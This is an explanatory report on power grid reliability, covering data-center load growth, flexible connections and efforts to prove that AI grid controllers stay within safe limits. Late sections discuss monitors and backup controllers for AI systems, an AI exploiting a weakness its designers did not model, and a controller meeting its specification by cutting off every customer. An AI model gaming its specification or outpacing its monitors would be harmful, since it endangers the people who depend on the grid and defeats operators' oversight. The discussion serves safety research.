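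PJM forecasts a peak of about 166,000 MW for summer 2028, some 9,600 MW higher than for 2026. By a rough calculation, if only half of that growth arrived, PJM would need about 4,500 MW less credited capacity, and the shortage in the July auction would shrink from 6,831 MW to about 2,300 MW. PJM would still miss the one-day-in-ten-years standard in 2028 unless it bought more capacity.

Overbuilding has become expensive. O'Leary compares a gas plant that opened in Ohio in 2023 and cost $907 per kilowatt with one announced in Pennsylvania at $3,467 per kilowatt. At the higher price, building 4,800 MW of plants for data centers that never opened would cost nearly $17 billion, and other customers could pay for much of it.

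O'Leary also argues, less convincingly, that the 20% reserve margin already provides for caution. Planners need most of that margin for plant failures and extreme weather, which will occur even if the load forecast is right, and PJM did not obtain 20% in its last two auctions.

### Many data centers disconnecting at once

Data center load can also endanger the grid if it disappears within seconds. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led data centers to disconnect about 1,500 MW of load at the same time. That is about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and losing it left the grid with too much generation.

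NERC's review of the incident found that the line's automatic switches tried several times to restore it, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centers have batteries and backup generators to protect their computers from such dips. Some of the controls switched data centers to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, a small change on a grid as large as the Eastern Interconnection. Local voltage, a greater concern, rose to about 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

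Each data center's equipment worked as its owner intended. The danger was that many owners in the same area used similar settings, so one fault affected them all, much as one freeze disabled many power plants in Texas. As with the voltage failure in Spain and Portugal, an adequacy study would not reveal this problem.

Utility Dive reported that load losses of this kind have occurred in the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022. NERC (2026) says existing planning studies did not predict them. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that backup power systems, cooling equipment and protective controls can cut or restore demand so quickly that planners' models may miss the change.

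NERC first issued recommendations in September 2025 and found that most companies lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid, including collecting detailed data on how data centers behave and using it in studies of new connections. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that some load reductions and power swings happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

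Companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions by 3 August but face no penalty for not carrying them out, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Howland's *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (2026) reported that in July FERC set deadlines for developing binding standards.

### Flexible connections

New power plants take years to build, so PJM and state regulators are also considering whether data centers could draw less power from the grid when it is scarce. Under a flexible connection, a data center can join the grid before there is enough capacity to serve it at all times. In return, it agrees to reduce its draw to a set level when the grid operator asks. To do so, it might run its own generators, discharge batteries, or postpone some computing or move it to another region.

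In January 2026, PJM's board encouraged large customers to bring their own generation. Those that don't may have to cut their demand in emergencies, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The board has since made further decisions on an interim service for large loads during capacity shortages, according to the Pennsylvania PUC (2026). DiGangi (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment* that the commission was due to consider rules for curtailing data centers in September.

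The main advantage of contracts that limit data centers' power use when supply is scarce is that planners no longer need to know exactly how many data centers will open. Suppose a region's other customers will need 100,000 MW at the peak, and its data centers could need 5,000 to 15,000 MW. With ordinary connections, planners must choose a number between 105,000 and 115,000 MW and may be wrong by thousands. If contracts limit all the data centers together to 2,000 MW in hours when supply is scarce, planners need capacity for at most 102,000 MW in those hours, whether companies build a third of the projects or all of them. The forecast for the other customers can still be wrong.

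The guarantee then depends on whether the data centers keep to the limit. In the example, if they have grown to 15,000 MW and deliver only 90% of the promised reduction, the operator has to find another 1,300 MW when supply is already tight. If they don't reduce their demand at all, the operator is 13,000 MW short, and other customers may lose power.

The six-unit grid shows how reliable such a promise must be. With its new 100 MW data center running every day, the grid had an LOLE of 1.12. If the data center always disconnects when the grid is short, the LOLE for everyone else returns to 0.053, and the grid meets the standard. If it fails to disconnect one time in ten, the LOLE is

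$$0.053 + 0.1 \times (1.12 - 0.053) \approx 0.16$$

and the grid fails. To keep the LOLE below 0.1, the data center would have to respond at least 96% of the time. This assumes that its failures have nothing to do with the weather. If its backup generators tend to freeze or run out of fuel on the same days as power plants fail, the result for a given response rate could be worse.

A financial penalty has to be large to give companies enough reason to comply. If a 100 MW data center ignores a request to stop drawing grid power for three hours, other customers could lose 300 MWh. At the $35,000 per MWh that Texas uses for the value of lost load, that would cost them $10.5 million. With a much smaller penalty, a company could find it cheaper to keep its computers running and pay, and even a large penalty compensates people only after the blackout.

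Operators can get a stronger guarantee from a switch that lets them disconnect the data center themselves. Planners could test the switch regularly and measure how often it works. But disconnecting thousands of megawatts at once could cause the same jump in voltage and frequency as the fault in Virginia, so operators would need to cut the load in stages and restore it gradually.

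## Safety guarantees for AI that controls power grids

Cutting off thousands of megawatts of data centers in stages, then restoring them gradually, would take a rapid series of decisions, each depending on the last. Researchers are training AI systems to make such decisions for batteries, car chargers and generators. Some also want to prove that these systems will keep the grid within safe limits. Like the one-day-in-ten-years standard, such a proof holds only if the real grid behaves as modeled.

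### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a guarantee with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

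They think tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a safety-critical system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without an intervention. A grid that averages one shortage per decade has the same chance of going a decade without one. The test also loses its value if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

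A world model can allow for things nobody can predict, such as how people will behave, by specifying a set of possible behaviors without giving each one a probability. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under every behavior in the set. Grid operators' N-1 criterion similarly requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single major component, regardless of how likely that loss is.

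An adequacy study has rough equivalents of all three parts.

| | Adequacy study | AI controller on a local network |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Past weather, a load forecast and plant outage rates | Equations for the flow of power, and limits on how far load and solar output can depart from the forecast |
| Safety specification | LOLE of at most 0.1 days a year | Voltages and line currents stay within limits |
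| Verifier | A simulation that counts shortage days | A proof or bound that covers every case in the model |

The comparison breaks down over time. Planners size a fleet of power plants years ahead, and other people can spend months checking their study. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, mostly with nobody checking them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved inside the model holds in the real world for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

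$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, a five-minute controller's guarantee has a 99.97% chance of holding for a whole day but only a 90% chance of holding for a whole year, which allows about one failure in ten years. To match this, a controller that acts every four seconds would need a model that is wrong at most once in about 75 million steps. Real errors would also cluster, because a model that is wrong about a freeze is wrong for days.

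An AI system that controls a grid also changes the load it predicts, whereas a PJM forecast of a high peak does not make customers use more electricity. If the system expects a peak at 6 p.m. and delays thousands of car chargers until 9 p.m., it may create a 9 p.m. peak that appears nowhere in its training data. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift like this, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself.

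A controller could satisfy the specification in the table by disconnecting every customer, since a network that carries no power has no overloaded lines. The designers would have to add a limit on disconnecting customers, and perhaps another on cost.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a programme to which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, committed £59 million over four years. David Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives grid balancing as an early example of the programme's use and puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022–23. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) puts it at over £3 billion a year. Neither explains what its figure includes, but on either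 figure, saving 2% for one year would exceed the programme's budget.

In the method Dalrymple describes, engineers and AI systems would turn a requirement such as "never let voltage drop below this level" into equations. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller satisfies them, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. After that, operators would keep checking that the real grid matched the model.

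ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to a first round of ten teams working on applications and planned a second round of £8.4 million. The applications area included SAGEflex, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. The project dealt with the millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric cars that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. A central computer would struggle to direct them all, so researchers have tried giving each device its own learning program, an approach called multi-agent reinforcement learning. The industry has not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees, according to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

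Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe a training method in *GradMAP* that PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists as one of two key outputs. They trained 1,000 small neural networks, each controlling one household's battery, heat pump or generator on a simulated local grid with 123 buses. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.) Each network receives only local information, such as the time, price and voltage at its own connection, and does not communicate with the others. During training, a model of the grid calculates how far their combined actions push voltages past the limits, and the method adjusts all the networks to reduce the excess.

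Engineers measure voltage "per unit", with 1 as the normal level, and the limits in this test were 0.95 and 1.05. On one test day, networks trained on prices alone pushed the voltage 0.0362 above the upper limit. Networks trained with the grid's limits exceeded it by 0.0095, but the day's cost was about 6% higher, at $4,724 instead of $4,452. Over 31 days, the method was about 12% cheaper than leaving the batteries idle.

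This is a substantial improvement, and training took only 15 minutes on a single workstation. But the voltage still exceeded the limit, and Zhou and colleagues did not prove how far it could exceed the limit on a day they had not simulated. The result therefore does not supply the guarantee the industry lacked.

The other output is a method for data centers to help steady the grid's frequency by briefly limiting the power of their AI chips. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* describes a similar system and says this service must respond in less than a second and within a tight tolerance.

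ARIA changed direction before SAGEflex ended. It canceled an £18 million effort to develop specialized AI for the programme and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped the second round of physical applications, though it let existing projects finish, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than the agency expected. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to use powerful AI while the riskiest models might still be kept from general release, but concluded that this plan had failed.

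*Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that Ammann, the programme's new director, published in May 2026, still names grid balancing as a possible application. She cites software that survived sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter, because engineers had proved parts of it correct. Software is easier to start with than a grid because code defines most of a program's behavior, while a grid's behavior also depends on the weather and its customers.

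Ammann also concedes that it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She proposes using a certificate instead, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height falls at every step, the ball must settle at the bottom, so there is no need to trace each path it could take.

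Suppose a controller reduces any deviation in frequency, $x$, by a fifth at each step. The function $V = x^2$ then shrinks to 64% of its previous value each time, so the frequency returns to normal from any starting point. For a real grid, AI could search for a function that also shrinks at every step, and a small, trusted program could check that it does.

### A worst-case bound worked by hand

Another kind of guarantee covers everything a neural network could output over a stated range of inputs. A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that it reads the load, $x$, and decides how much generation to schedule, $y$, both in gigawatts (GW):

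$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x-40) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x-60)$$

$$y = 43 + 1.1\,h_1 - 0.45\,h_2$$

The specification requires the schedule to exceed load by at least 2.3 GW, the amount of fast reserves ERCOT had to keep in 2021. The designers want a guarantee for every load from 40 GW to 67.208 GW, the highest load in ERCOT's scenarios for that winter.

The quickest method bounds each step of the network's calculation in turn. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 27.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 7.2, so the schedule lies between 39.8 and 72.9 GW. Comparing the lowest schedule with the highest load gives a possible shortfall of about 27 GW. This bound is valid but useless, because the method ignores that $h_1$, $h_2$ and the load all rise together, and the network never schedules 39.8 GW when the load is 67 GW.

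Splitting the range where the second unit switches on solves the problem:

$$y - x = \begin{cases} 0.1x - 1 & \text{for } 40 \le x \le 60 \\ 26 - 0.35x & \text{for } 60 \le x \le 67.208 \end{cases}$$

The smallest margin is 3 GW in the first part, at a load of 40 GW, and 2.48 GW in the second, at a load of 67.208 GW. Both exceed 2.3 GW, so the network meets the specification at every load in the range, including untested ones.

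The guarantee covers loads only up to 67.208 GW. On the morning of 15 February 2021, Texans would have used about 75.573 GW if the power had stayed on. At that load, the network schedules about 450 MW less than customers need. A different network with the same certificate might have performed well, since the certificate does not cover loads this high.

The guarantee also covers only the neural network's decision. The neural network would schedule the same generation whether or not the plants had frozen, so a useful guarantee for Texas would also need a range for how much generating capacity could fail.

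### Proofs for larger networks

The number of "on" and "off" combinations to check grows from at most four with two hidden units to possibly more than $10^{30}$ with 100. Researchers therefore avoid checking each combination and use approximations that preserve more of the relationship between input and output than the quick method does.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used one such approximation when training their networks to reduce the worst possible violation over the whole range, not just the violations in the training examples. The networks find the cheapest generator settings that serve the load within the grid's limits. Operators use conventional solvers for this, but a neural network can evaluate thousands of cases in the time a solver takes for one.

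The method substantially reduced worst-case violations in tests on grids of 57 to 793 buses. This work was also the first to check every operating limit in this way for neural networks that handle large grids. However, a "verified" network may still break a limit. If the worst case exceeds a limit, the proof shows only how large the violation could be.

The choice of what the network predicts also involves a trade-off. If it predicts only the generators' settings, a conventional solver has to calculate the rest of the grid's state, and the usual proof methods cannot carry bounds through that solver. If it predicts the voltage at every bus, the proof is easier, but supply and demand may not quite balance. Giraud and colleagues accept a total mismatch of up to 1%. With Texas demand at 67,208 MW, that would be about 670 MW, the output of a large power plant, and other equipment would have to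 make up the difference.

Other researchers limit each customer to an operating envelope, the range of power that the customer may draw or send back at a given time. If everyone stays inside their envelope, the local network stays within its limits, whatever software controls the devices. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) calculates envelopes that hold as long as forecast errors stay within set bounds. In a test on a 3,589-bus network, coordinating just 20 customers widened the total range of power available by about 43%.

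*Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (Kazi and Sundar, 2026) calculates the largest increase in load that a local network can absorb before it breaks a limit. With this figure, an operator knows in advance where the guarantee ends. The proof applies to a simplified, linear model of power flow, so the true maximum may differ somewhat.

### Guarantees from past errors

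Forecasters often can't state a firm limit on the load, but they can say how often their forecasts have been wrong and by how much. Conformal prediction uses that record to give a probabilistic guarantee, and it works with any forecasting model, including neural networks whose inner workings are not understood.

A forecaster can set a margin of error using 99 past days that were not used to train the model. The forecaster sorts the errors from those days by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on each side of tomorrow's forecast. If tomorrow is like those days, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the load has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

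The method requires that tomorrow resemble the past. In the months before France's first lockdown, a standard model's typical error was 1,085 MW. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% margin would have been about 1,800 MW. In the first month of lockdown, the typical error rose to 2,961 MW, and the same margin would have covered the load only about 45% of the time, or less, because most of the errors were in the same direction. Some versions of the method widen the margin each time the load falls outside it, much as the adaptive French forecasts adjusted to their errors, but they can detect a change only after such a miss.

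The 90% is also an average over all days. A 99% margin can fail on three or four days a year, and these may be the coldest days, when a failure matters most. Loss of load expectation (LOLE) is an average too, so it doesn't show when failures are concentrated in severe storms.

Guaranteeing that failures will be rare requires a very long record of past errors. A forecaster would need errors from at least 3,649 past days to promise no more than one miss in 3,650 days, the rate in the one-day-in-ten-years standard. With only that many, the margin would equal the largest error in ten years, so a single unusual day would determine it.

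### Thousands of devices and one price

Load is predictable partly because households make most of their choices independently. AI could weaken that independence if it uses the same information to control many devices.

If 100,000 electric cars each charge at 7 kW for two hours, starting at random times through an eight-hour night, on average a quarter of them are charging at any moment. Their combined load averages 175 MW, with a standard deviation of only about 1 MW. But if each car has software that schedules charging for the lowest price, and electricity is cheapest from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m., all 100,000 cars start at 1 a.m. The load jumps by 700 MW, then falls by the same amount at 3 a.m. With a million cars, the jump would be 7,000 MW, more than four times the load that data centers in Virginia dropped in July 2024.

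This can happen without the cars communicating, because each can learn separately that electricity is cheap at 1 a.m. If the extra demand then raises the price at that hour, they may all move to another hour the next night, and forecasts based on the previous week will be wrong again.

In the Oxford simulation, Zhou and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on prices alone. The networks cut demand or raised generation together during the afternoon price peak, which pushed the voltage too high. *Cross-Atlantic Research Agenda for Scalable Grid Architectures and Distributed Flexibility* (2026) argues that markets and uniform signals alone cannot coordinate batteries, heaters and cars, because these devices respond differently and communication takes time.

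Chargers could wait a random time before starting. If the 100,000 cars spread their starts over half an hour, the load would rise by about 23 MW a minute instead of all at once. It would still reach 700 MW, which could overload the local network. Operating envelopes would limit the peak as well.

Researchers can also train chargers to keep the network's voltage within limits. On a 33-bus network, the method in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) reduced voltage violations by about 45% and costs by about 10% compared with other learning methods, though more than half of the violations remained. In *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026) tested independent learning programs under changing prices, including fleets in which groups of cars used different strategies. This variety might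 help, since cars with different strategies are less likely to charge at the same time.

### AI in control rooms

People still make most of the major decisions in control rooms. Dalrymple describes operators who watch thousands of readings and route power with help from automatic systems that follow fixed rules, such as switching on backup power when the voltage drops. Machine learning already helps forecast load, and newer projects aim to advise the operators. Britain's system operator, NESO, is prototyping a tool called Volta for "control room operations and decision support", according to its *AI First design discovery and prototyping*. LF Energy, which supports open-source software for the power industry, describes a similar project called AINETUS, with contributions from France's grid operator, RTE.

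Research on AI that acts on its own still takes place mostly in simulators. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a set of test problems developed with transmission operators, lets learning programs reconfigure substations and change generators' output on RTE's simulation platform.

Language models could do some of an engineer's work, such as reading a request, choosing which calculations to run and explaining the results. But they are poor at the calculations themselves and can produce a schedule that looks reasonable but breaks physical limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a system report a number only if it came from a trusted solver and passed a separate check. A language model that scheduled car charging without a solver left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as a version that called one.

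The check cannot make the system solve every problem. In another test, an AI agent tried to repair 39 simulated cases in which lost equipment had pushed a grid past its limits. It fully repaired 17 and reduced total violations by 52.3%. Under the proposed rule, the system should report a failure in the other 22 cases, and an engineer would have to take over.

### Whether a grid model can support a proof

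A safety guarantee for a power grid depends on facts that can't be proved mathematically, such as whether gas wells will keep flowing in a freeze. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

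Both replies are reasonable, though stating assumptions explicitly helps only if people act on them. The 2021 Texas reserve study disclosed in a footnote that it left out mass failures in winter.

Their other reply is weaker. They argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must also be possible. But causing one blackout takes much less knowledge of a grid than preventing all of them. An AI system could do great damage by exploiting a single weakness that its designers left out of the model.

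Designers can allow for some of what they don't know by being conservative. In the example worked by hand, changing 0.45 to 0.1 would keep the margin at 5 GW for every load above 60 GW, so the guarantee would extend to 75.573 GW and beyond. This would require about 2.5 GW of extra generation at a load of 67.208 GW, and the guarantee would not hold if the plants needed to supply it did not exist or could not run.

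Operators can also monitor whether the grid is still within the range that the guarantee covers. In Texas, load passed 67,208 MW on the evening of 14 February, hours before the first power cuts, and the previous day's forecast had predicted that it would. A simple alarm could have warned operators that the grid was leaving the certified range. However, monitoring depends on accurate readings, and frozen instruments gave false ones during the storm.

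When an alarm sounds, something else has to take over from the AI controller. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and the same is true of a grid. They recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together. On a grid, the backup could be a conventional solver and human operators. As a further safeguard, automatic switches can cut off customers when the frequency falls, without needing a forecast.

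The backup controller has to take over while recovery is still possible. If it needs 2,300 MW of reserves and the AI system has run them down to 500 MW to save money, it takes over too late. The verifier therefore has to show that every action the AI system takes leaves the backup enough time and reserves to recover. This may be easier than proving that a large neural network always makes good decisions, because the proof can focus on the simpler backup controller and a rule that blocks any action from which the backup could not recover.
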